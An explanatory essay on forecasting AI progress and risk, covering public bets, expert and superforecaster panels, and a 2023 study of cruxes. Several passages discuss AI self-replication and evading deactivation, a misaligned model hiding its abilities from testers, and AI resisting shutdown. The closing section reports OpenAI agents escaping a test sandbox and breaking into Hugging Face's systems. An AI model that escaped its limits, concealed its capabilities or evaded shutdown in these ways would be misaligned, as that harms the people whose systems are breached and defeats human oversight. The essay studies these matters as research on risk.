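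Yudkowsky and Christiano bet "epistemic credit" rather than money. They measured it in bits, where one bit means having given twice as much probability as the other person to what happened. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky stood to gain more because both men expected AI to fail. Christiano first suggested that, if an AI won, an observer who had trusted them equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight. He withdrew this after a commenter objected that neither of them had thought about the Olympiad for more than a few hours.

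Unlike the tournament's participants, Christiano also said how the result would change his mind. A gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves very suddenly, from 30% to perhaps 50%. The first change doubles the odds, and the second slightly more than doubles them. He gave the medal an 8% chance. Since his current probability should equal the weighted average of his probabilities after each possible outcome, four years without a medal should have lowered the 25% to about 23.7%. He did not mention this smaller update, though he thought it far more likely.

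When OpenAI announced its result, two commenters disagreed about whether it already met the standard of the bet. The bet's terms were based on an official challenge that required the AI to be open-source. Yudkowsky had foreseen this problem in 2021 and said he was forecasting whether the technical capability would exist. A prediction market on the question later resolved to yes, and *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* includes a comment that Christiano had confirmed it.

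He did better on a second forecast, which gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. To avoid arguments, he defined the hardest problem by a rule. It would be problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or was algebra while problem 3 was combinatorics. In either case, it would be problem 3. In 2024 a Google system solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed. But problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the solution did not count. In 2025 problem 6 was combinatorics, and neither gold-winning system solved it.

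The threshold was clear enough, an AI met it, and the loser accepted the verdict. It is harder to tell whether his beliefs moved as promised. The thread does not give his new probabilities, and they would be difficult to interpret because he made the promise before ChatGPT existed, and by July 2025 he had three years of other evidence about AI. A promise to go "from 25% to 40%" can be checked only if little other evidence arrives in the meantime. A promise to double one's odds would stay checkable for longer, but even that depends on how surprising the medal still is when an AI wins it. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal was hardly informative by then, because the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved.

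Christiano had warned that the bet was "mostly just a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in. He did not think it bore much on their main disagreement, which was whether AI progress would be continuous. They had looked for better questions but found none that they clearly disagreed on and that would resolve in time. Yudkowsky proposed some predictions that he thought fitted Christiano's picture better than his own, such as the world economy doubling in four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until the world was close to ending. After the medal, a reader admitted having "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

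### Exams, novels and number theory

Bryan Caplan, an economist who had never lost a public bet, conceded more quickly. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on one of his exams, he bet Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, that no AI would get A's on at least five out of six of his exams by January 2029. That March, GPT-4 got an A on a new exam, and Caplan wrote that he would probably lose. The bet used exams he already set and graded as part of his job, so he had little room to argue that they measured the wrong thing.

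Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, chose a broader test at the end of 2024. They listed ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to charity, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000. Those odds make sense for Brundage only if he is at least 91% confident of winning. Some of the tasks, such as translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, can be judged fairly objectively. Reasonable judges might disagree about others, such as writing a book good enough to win a Pulitzer or making a discovery worthy of a Nobel. Brundage needs eight of the ten, so he can't win on the objective tasks alone.

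The mathematician Daniel Litt has a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, and Litt himself will judge the outcome. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025) gives the terms. Besiroglu wins if, by March 2030, an AI can write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in mathematics, was publishing in 2025. The AI must work without detailed mathematical guidance and spend no more than $100,000 on computing per paper. Litt offered odds of 3 to 1, so he must have thought Besiroglu's chance of winning was below one in four.

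In February 2026, Litt described the standard a little differently, as the level of "the best few papers published in 2025". This is stricter, since the *Annals* publishes far more than a few papers a year. Litt was both bettor and judge, so he could have used the difference to avoid conceding, but he did not. Four years before the deadline, he wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet", in the statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He also said he had been slowly revising his timelines over the past year.

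None of these bets is about whether AI is dangerous, but Caplan has another that is. In 2017 he paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. Yudkowsky had to be paid first because he could not collect after the world ended. GPT-4's A on an economics exam gave Caplan good reason to expect to lose his bet with Barnett, but it does not require him to expect to lose this one.

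### Asking the same people again

A bet is settled only once, often years after it is made. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which started in mid-2025, instead surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month or so, and sometimes repeats a question to see whose forecasts have changed. Some of its early forecasts were soon out of date. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. There are seven of these mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and AI has since solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

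The panel's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, was the first to repeat a question from the original round. The question was how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers.

| Average expected level | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 |
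|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the two groups halved. This seems to be how one would hope a group that had underestimated AI would respond. But three quarters of the experts and superforecasters who answered both times stayed within one point of their first answer, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

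On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. The panel asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts. Superforecasters also expected AGI in 2047, compared with 2050 for experts. The question defined AGI as AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had predicted slower progress than experts on all four AI results that surprised both groups. The two projects had different participants, so the reversal doesn't prove that individual forecasters changed their minds.

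Both groups may still be underestimating the pace of progress. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest tasks on which an AI met the 80% standard took humans about an hour and a half. Experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

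The ninth survey, in May and June, described a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Experts then gave the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The first two columns below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and the overall figures come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

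| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | – |

These conditional forecasts are fairly coherent. If the two scenarios were the only possibilities, the overall figures for both 2030 and 2050 would imply about a one-in-four chance of rapid progress. This is only a rough check, because medians from a crowd need not add up like one person's probabilities, and progress may fall somewhere between the two scenarios. A typical expert who learned that AI was about to surpass the best humans at almost everything would raise their 2050 forecast from 2% to 5%, a real change but still far from thinking the outcome likely.

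Experts and superforecasters agree much more closely about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Someone who doubts that AI will cause extinction can therefore still expect it to cause serious harm, and one such event would not show that they were wrong.

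The ninth survey asked when American, British or EU authorities would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count, because the company had already released both models. The ruling follows from the question's wording, but people who wanted to know whether a government would step in against a dangerous model learned more from the suspension than the question's official status suggests.

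### From capability to danger

A survey after the 2022 tournament gives a rough idea of how much disagreement about danger would remain if every question about capability were settled in favour of those concerned about AI. Participants estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' estimate was 0.225% without that assumption and 1% with it, while the estimate from the few AI experts who answered rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and still six times as high with it, even though assuming AGI concedes far more about capability than a gold medal in mathematics would.

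Participants' written arguments from the tournament explain why. Many sceptics doubted that AGI was coming, and also thought that even a hostile AI would find it extremely hard to kill everyone, because millions of people live in remote places and armies would fight back. Benchmark results provide no evidence on that second point. They don't even settle how close AGI is, because people disagree about what benchmarks measure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of "AI 2027", and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They could agree on how quickly scores will rise and still disagree about AGI, because Erdil thinks scores are a poorer guide to it than Lifland does.

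Lifland and two of his co-authors have tried to work out where they agree with their best-known critics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology", published in April 2025, the same month as "AI 2027", argues that AI will change the world gradually, as earlier inventions did. In November the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI will matter at least as much as the internet, but that it may still fail at routine real-world tasks in 2029. If so, neither the failures nor the economic gains of the next few years will be good evidence for one camp over the other.

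Kapoor and his co-authors also agree on much of policy. They agree that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human intentions, so safety can't rest on training alone. They also agree that AI should not control critical systems autonomously, that developers should be open to independent audits, and that governments should be able to track what companies are building. The two camps have very different forecasts, so people can agree on what to do about AI without first agreeing on how it will develop.

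Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with "AI 2027" about what will happen when AI systems automate AI research. "AI 2027" predicts that progress will accelerate rapidly around that time and that superintelligence could follow within the decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expect steady improvement from year to year. This is a promising crux because people may be able to observe the outcome fairly soon.

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tested a similar crux in a pilot survey. They asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would speed up threefold before 2029, so that some two-year period would see as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress by "effective compute", which counts both the computing power that goes into a model and the savings from better algorithms. Participants also said what they would think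 if certain test results came in.

At first, experts gave the speed-up a 20% chance and superforecasters gave it 8%. If AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, they gave it 20.5% and 18%. The gap nearly closed, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised their estimate. Beating humans on research tasks lasting a day would have made little difference to the forecasts, because many participants already expected that by 2027.

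The survey then asked about extreme effects on society, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID. Experts gave each of the four events a median probability above 18%, and superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar factors when assuming a threefold or even tenfold speed-up, but the gap remained. The exact figures mean little because there were so few participants, some of whom differed by several orders of magnitude. The figures are also hard to check, since nobody can score a conditional forecast unless the condition comes true. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges.

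The written explanations are more informative than the medians. The experts generally took a threefold speed-up to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to transform energy use. Some superforecasters didn't think the speed-up implied AGI. Others doubted that even AGI would have such effects, because of physical limits and because people would intervene. METR recommended finding the source of this disagreement before running a larger survey. The Forecasting Research Institute had already brought concerned and sceptical forecasters together in 2023 to search for the cruxes between them.

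## The 2023 search for evidence that would change minds about AI risk

In the 2022 tournament, Karger and colleagues found that neither side materially changed the other's views, and some readers blamed the format. Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, had not been enough. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a smaller study on AI alone, in which participants helped find the questions whose answers would most change their views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results.

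### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, came from the tournament, where each had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained the forecast well. To find the concerned participants, the institute began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew the subject. It expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%, but three of the eleven started at 10% or lower. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

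The work lasted eight weeks, and the institute paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which both had to summarise the other's view and then look for cruxes. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls, and most of the remaining discussion was on an online forum. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this may be the most important century, and most of them attended sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The concerned participants had no matching reading list, so the design gave the sceptics more exposure to the opposing case.

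Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The staff turned the most promising into 33 short questions, which took participants about ten minutes each, and four in-depth questions, which took about an hour each. The in-depth questions concerned American regulation, dangerous capabilities, a pair of escalating disasters caused by AI, and explosive economic growth. The growth question runs to 2070, and all the others resolve by 2030.

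For every question, participants gave the chance that the answer would be yes, and their probability of U if it was. The institute then calculated their probability of U if the answer was no, since the two probabilities, weighted by the chance of each answer, must average to their current probability of U. It dropped thirteen of the 647 sets of forecasts. Six still implied a negative probability after the institute had asked for corrections, and seven implied that catastrophe would be certain or impossible if the answer was no.

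### What moved during the eight weeks

The median sceptic's probability of U rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said that governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously than they had expected or allowed for. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. A fourth had learned that early humans wiped out fewer related species than the participant had thought, and a fifth now gave more weight to futures in which AI takes over without killing everyone. The sixth gave no reason.

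Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. One of the five had started at one in a hundred million. This sceptic put the chance that the next seven years would change that forecast at perhaps 50%, and thought the change would almost certainly be upwards. "Then the obvious occurred to me: maybe that means my forecast is too low." The sceptic multiplied it by ten and later, "with frankly very little in the way of logic", by ten again.

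That first correction followed from the rule about expected beliefs and required no new facts about AI. The concerned participants' changes are more awkward for the project, because these participants responded to evidence other than what they had named. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that concerned forecasters had often not expected particular policies to affect their views much, yet several changed their views a lot because of policy attention.

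The participants seem to have understood each other. When the institute asked them at the end for the best arguments on both sides, each camp's summary of its opponents' case largely matched what the opponents had written. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, which was that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. The report calls the evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in its main chapters and "strong" in its conclusion, and "moderate" fits better. Rosenberg and Karger (2025) chose a less hopeful subtitle for their later article in the journal *Risk Analysis*, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, which mentions only the "limits" of adversarial collaboration instead of its "potential and pitfalls".

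### How to score a crux

The institute scored each question in two ways. The value of information, or VOI, is how far a person expects the answer to move their own belief about U:

VOI = P(C) × KL[P(U|C), P(U)] + P(not C) × KL[P(U|not C), P(U)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability p lies from an old one q:

KL[p, q] = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

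The logarithms are to base 10. A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. KL is how much someone who has moved from q to p expects the move to improve their log score.

In the report's example, Alice puts U at 20% and gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will replicate itself and avoid shutdown. Alice would raise the forecast for U to 28% if this happens and lower it to 15.7% if it does not. The divergences between the original and updated forecasts are 0.00797 and 0.00267, so the value of information (VOI) is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045. The most informative question possible would be U itself, with a VOI of 0.217. This crux captures only about 2% of that maximum, but it would have ranked among the concerned group's best.

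The institute used logarithms because it thinks a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. But the formula on its own gives the second rise about nine times the value of the first. The first rise is larger only as a share of the maximum each person could learn, at 4.9% against 0.8%. The percentages are therefore a better guide than the raw scores for comparing sceptics with concerned participants.

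The value of discrimination, or VOD, applies the same idea to two people. If their probabilities of U are a and b, their disagreement D is KL[a, b] + KL[b, a], and

VOD = D now − [P(C) × D if C + P(not C) × D if not C]

The two people usually also differ about P(C), so the institute combines their estimates by taking the geometric mean of their odds. If VOD is positive, they should expect to disagree less once they learn the answer, and the question is called a convergent crux; if it is negative, they should expect to disagree more, and the crux is divergent.

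In an example of a very good convergent crux, one person puts the chance of AGI at 99% and the chance of doom at 60%, while another puts both at 1%. They agree that doom would be 60% likely if AGI arrived. Their disagreement is 1.28, and it would fall to zero if AGI arrived and rise to about 1.5 if it didn't. If their estimates of AGI are combined into a 50% chance, they should expect the disagreement to fall by 0.52, or about two fifths.

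### The best question they found

None of the real questions did nearly as well for a typical pair. The strongest convergent crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a project like it would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective strategies for replicating themselves, acquire resources effectively, and evade deactivation "in the wild". This was the best question, in its short or in-depth form, for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The runner-up was best for only seven.

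The report illustrates it with the median pair of participants on this question, a sceptic and a concerned participant given the aliases Blake and Yael, respectively.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15.0% | 31.5% | |
| U now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| U if the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| U if the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

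Blake's odds of a yes are 0.176 and Yael's are 0.460. The geometric mean of these odds is 0.285, which is a probability of 22.17%. The expected gap is therefore 0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, and the difference seems to come from a change of scale. The crux removes 5.35% of the pair's disagreement on the logarithmic scale, and taking 5.35% off 22.7 points gives almost exactly their figure. Either way, the expected reduction is about one percentage point.

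Even that small reduction depends on whose forecast one uses. The expected gap shrinks to about 20.9 points with Blake's 15% chance of a yes, but stays at 22.7 with Yael's 31.5%. Any expected convergence therefore comes from Blake's greater confidence that METR will find nothing.

Riley, who was concerned, and Flint, a sceptic, are a clearer example. Riley gave a 55% chance of a yes, and Flint gave 1%. By the institute's measure, the question should remove 23% of their disagreement, over four times as much as for Blake and Yael. Yet a yes would raise Flint's estimate of the risk only from 1.1% to 1.3%. The score is high because the combined chance of a yes is about 10%, so a no is much more likely, and a no would lower Riley's estimate from 30% to about 24%.

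If everyone keeps their word, a yes answer will move the median sceptic to 1%, ten times the starting figure, and leave the median concerned participant near 25%. A no answer will put them at 0.10% and 22.78%. In either case the two medians would be more than 22 points apart, so the groups would still disagree about how dangerous AI is. On the logarithmic scale, though, a sceptic who moved to 1% would have closed about two fifths of the distance to someone at 25%. An appendix gives different figures for the typical response to a yes, a rise from 0.1% to 0.25% among sceptics and from 22.9% to 30.5% among the concerned, which would leave the groups even further apart.

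Individuals would also move in opposite directions, which the group medians don't show. Kim and Gus, both sceptics, would rise to 5% after a yes, from 0.02% and 0.5% respectively. Kim called a self-replicating "AGI virus" incredibly scary. Five concerned participants would rise by 5 to 20 points, but Ume, also concerned, would fall from 60% to 3%. Ume thought that a misaligned system able to do all this would either take over or be clever enough to hide its abilities, so a model that let testers see them would probably be aligned. Others would be reassured that the testing had worked, or that governments would respond.

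Under the terms of the question, METR or its equivalent sets the standard for "effective", and a panel decides if several such projects disagree. The terms are less clear about what a yes would mean. James, a sceptic, worried about a result that amounted to "Yes, but only barely", and Blake thought the question was partly about whether testers could pressure a model into behaving this way in artificial conditions. Eve suspected that safety organisations had an incentive to announce that the criteria had been met. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted its summary on LessWrong, a commenter was confused by the criteria and argued that one would be much harder to meet than the rest for a model built to run on specialised hardware, because it would take a team of engineers by human standards. Two people could therefore agree on the wording and on how much a yes should change their views,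 but still disagree about whether the criteria had been met.

### Each side waits for its own

The questions that mattered most to sceptics mostly differed from those that mattered most to concerned participants. Each cell of the table lists the median sceptic first and the median concerned participant second.

| By 2030 | Chance of yes | U if yes | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster from the tournament puts AI catastrophe at 5% or more | 5% / 30% | 1% / 28% | 1.15% / 0.43% |
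| METR or a similar group finds the three dangerous abilities | 1% / 25% | 1% / 25% | 0.90% / 1.35% |
| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% / 40% | 0.75% / 25% | 0.45% / 0% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% / 20% | 0.10% / 6% | 0% / 2.43% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% / 11.5% | 0.20% / 40% | 0.00% / 2.04% |
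| Experts chosen by the concerned camp accept an in-principle solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 0.10% / 2% | 0.01% / 1.51% |
| The US economy grows by an average of 4% a year or more | 10% / 25% | 0.10% / 25% | 0% / 0% |

Several topics that fill the public debate were nearly worthless as cruxes. Besides economic growth, these included a law requiring tests before AI systems are deployed and AI becoming a partisan issue, neither of which would shift the median participant in either camp. AI proofs of famous theorems also seem unlikely to convert anyone. One question asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, the Collatz conjecture or one of Hilbert's unsolved problems. If it did, the median sceptic would put the risk at 0.12%, compared with 0.10% if it didn't, and the median concerned participant would be slightly less worried, at 20% instead of 23.75%.

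Of the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative one for each camp was about its own peers. If alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs. "They seem to think very differently to me," wrote Gus, who saw little reason to follow people who had failed to convince him now. Concerned participants would learn much more from superforecasters changing their minds than sceptics would from alignment researchers doing so, but far less than they would from their own peers doing so.

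This made the crux about alignment researchers the most divergent. In the report's example, Riley's estimate would fall from 30% to 15% if the researchers halved theirs and rise to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% in both cases. (That figure appears to be the typing error mentioned above, but correcting it to 0.0001% would hardly affect the result.) Both thought the researchers were unlikely to halve their estimates, so the pair would probably end up nearly four percentage points further apart, because Riley would become more worried when the researchers did not change their minds.

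Rosenberg and colleagues think participants more likely saw a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence, which would convince them too. They doubt that participants simply meant to copy their friends. This inference is reasonable for one person, and it makes these questions good predictors of what people will believe. But the questions are poor thresholds because they don't identify the evidence that would have to come first. Nine of the eleven sceptics were also superforecasters themselves, and if all members of a group wait for its median to move, it may not move for a long time.

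One calculation in the report's appendix is more useful for finding thresholds. It weights the size of the sceptics' updates by the concerned group's estimate of how likely each answer is. By this measure, the METR question rises from eighth to second place among the sceptics' cruxes, and its median value becomes about 120 times higher. The concerned group expects a result that would shift the sceptics' views but that the sceptics consider very unlikely. The institute suggests looking for bets where the two rankings differ widely. Such a bet would not address U, but it would test whether one camp's expectations for the next few years were wrong.

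### A condition as a cause and as a sign

One of the in-depth questions asked whether the US government would implement at least five of twelve policy ideas published by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 18% if it did and at about 28% if it didn't. These numbers don't support the conclusion that concerned participants think the policies would cut the risk by ten points.

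The institute asked participants for their probability of catastrophe conditional on "this question resolving positively (by 2030)". Participants could imagine today's world with only the policies added and estimate what the policies would cause, or they could imagine learning in 2030 that the policies had passed and consider what that would reveal about the world. Rosenberg and colleagues explain the difference with regulation. A law might make AI safer, but governments might also have passed it because AI had become frightening, so someone could be more worried on learning of the law without thinking that it does harm. From the written explanations, the institute judged that most participants had the second reading in mind, so it declined to say which events participants thought would be good or bad in themselves.

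The question about growth was whether world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in some year up to 2070. Ten participants would be more worried if it did, eight would be less worried, and four would not change their minds. Vincent, who was concerned, thought that AI capable of transforming the economy would have a lot in common with AI capable of ending the world, and put U at 60% with such growth and 14% without it. Stella, from the same camp, put U at 1% with such growth and 20% without it. She had noticed that the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, and reasoned that growth that counted would suggest people had learned to control very powerful systems. The camps had spent much of their time on whether such growth would happen, with median estimates of 2% and 43%, but had no shared view of what it would mean for AI risk.

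The same difficulty has a longer history in the debate over futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies by betting on their results. Traders bet on what will happen if a government adopts a policy, and the organisers cancel the bets if it does not. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the resulting prices don't measure the policy's effects. If the chance of A given B is 90%, someone who observes B should expect A, but bringing B about may not make A 90% likely. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* makes the same argument with an example in which a society that uses such markets picks the wrong policy. Hanson replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the problem is small and that betting on decisions made at random would solve it, because a coin toss gives no information about the state of the world.

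Hanson's remedy works for some policies, but nobody can toss a coin to decide whether great powers go to war or whether METR finds a dangerous model. The criticism is less serious than it first seems, though, when the aim is to hold people to their word. A person who promises to update on an event needs to know what they will think when they hear of it, which is the second reading. It would be a mistake to give a legislature the same number as an estimate of what a law would achieve. Two people might also answer the same question in different senses, in which case the calculated VOD reflects a misunderstanding.

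Alex Lawsen, who commented on a draft, raised a related problem. When asked about an AI that resists being shut down, a worried person may picture a system defying powerful governments, while a relaxed person may picture an incident that only technically meets the criteria. They will then report very different updates, even though they might respond identically to any particular incident. Describing the event in more detail would help, but no description can cover everything.

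More time on a question could also change the answers a lot. After ten minutes on the pair of escalating disasters, the median concerned participant thought these would raise the risk to 37%. After about an hour on a nearly identical question, the figure was 17%, lower than most of them had started with, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. On the Muehlhauser policies, the sceptics first gave a 15% chance that at least four would be in force, and later a 50% chance that at least five would. The concerned group went from 65% to 36%. With only eleven people in each camp, the institute found that just a few of its rankings were robust to chance, including the top places among the concerned group's cruxes. Much of the sceptics' list was not robust.

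### Disagreements that 2030 will not settle

The camps were closer on some large questions than their estimates of U suggest. Both expected AI to surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They also gave similar chances of AI causing a very bad outcome, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being, within the next thousand years. The sceptics put this at 30% and the concerned at 40%, but they disagreed about when it would happen. The concerned gave a 35% chance of such an outcome before 2100 and only 4% over the following nine centuries, while the sceptics gave 7.6% for this century, 12% for the next and 20% for the time after that. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned gave a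 median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450.

Sceptics attributed the long delay to the last few tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and the time societies take to adopt new technology. On this view, six or seven years of observation can't reveal much about the danger. But timing doesn't fully explain the disagreement. When the institute asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group said 32% and the sceptics 1%, so they disagree not only about whether some people would survive.

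The camps also started from different defaults. Teshi, who was in the concerned camp, said the sceptics multiplied together the probabilities of everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned did the same for everything that must go right for it to survive. The first method makes extinction look unlikely, and the second makes survival look unlikely. Both camps accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would go on living safely beside something much cleverer than themselves. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations, while the concerned thought past cases were little help in judging something unprecedented.

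Commenters on the institute's announcement disagreed about whom this reflected badly on. One suggested that the concerned have to rely on theory because anyone who predicts a break with history must explain why it will happen. Another accepted this but argued that if a complicated argument fails to move a group of smart people with good forecasting records even to 1 or 2%, that is strong evidence that the argument isn't good enough. The second commenter's point has some force, but those records come mostly from questions that resolved within two years, and Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over many decades.

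A much larger study has since looked for the source of such disagreements without bringing anyone together. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to analyze what guests had said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. For each conclusion, the models listed the stated and unstated premises and sorted them into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then compared optimists with pessimists, pair by pair, to find where their reasoning first diverged. On existential risk, pairing 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones from different speakers gave 9,182 pairs, and the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of them.

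| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Two thirds of the root disagreements were about how things work or what will happen. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up, while Yampolskiy thinks control must eventually fail and there will be no second chance. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in disagreements about AI companions, because people disagreed about what counts as a real relationship, but the sample was too small to be sure.

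Koçak and colleagues cite the 2023 collaboration as independent support for their view that values are not the main problem, and it does offer some. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". But the collaboration was not designed to measure moral disagreement, and the institute attributed much of the remaining dispute to differences over what counts as good evidence. The podcast study has no separate category for such differences, so its models would have to classify a dispute over whether to trust long arguments under one of the five headings, or miss it. The models also had to infer 42.5% of the value premises across the whole collection, because speakers had left them unstated. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had reservations about only four, but people on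 a podcast may not give the reasons that persuaded them.

Koçak and colleagues are hopeful about disputes of this kind because forecasts can be updated as evidence accumulates and research can narrow causal disagreements. The 2023 participants would probably agree in principle, but they had spent two months looking for such evidence. The best question they found was expected to reduce the median pair's disagreement by about one percentage point.

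## Written predictions compared with the events of 2026

Three years after that search ended, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test and into other companies' computers. Concerned writers said this was what they had always predicted, and some sceptics said it was nothing new. Readers can check both claims against what people wrote beforehand, including the 2023 forecasts.

### How agents at OpenAI reached other companies

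OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent (a model that works through many steps by itself) had to break into a program and retrieve a piece of hidden data. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test, but meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions, took over parts of OpenAI's research systems and entered those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of the damage.

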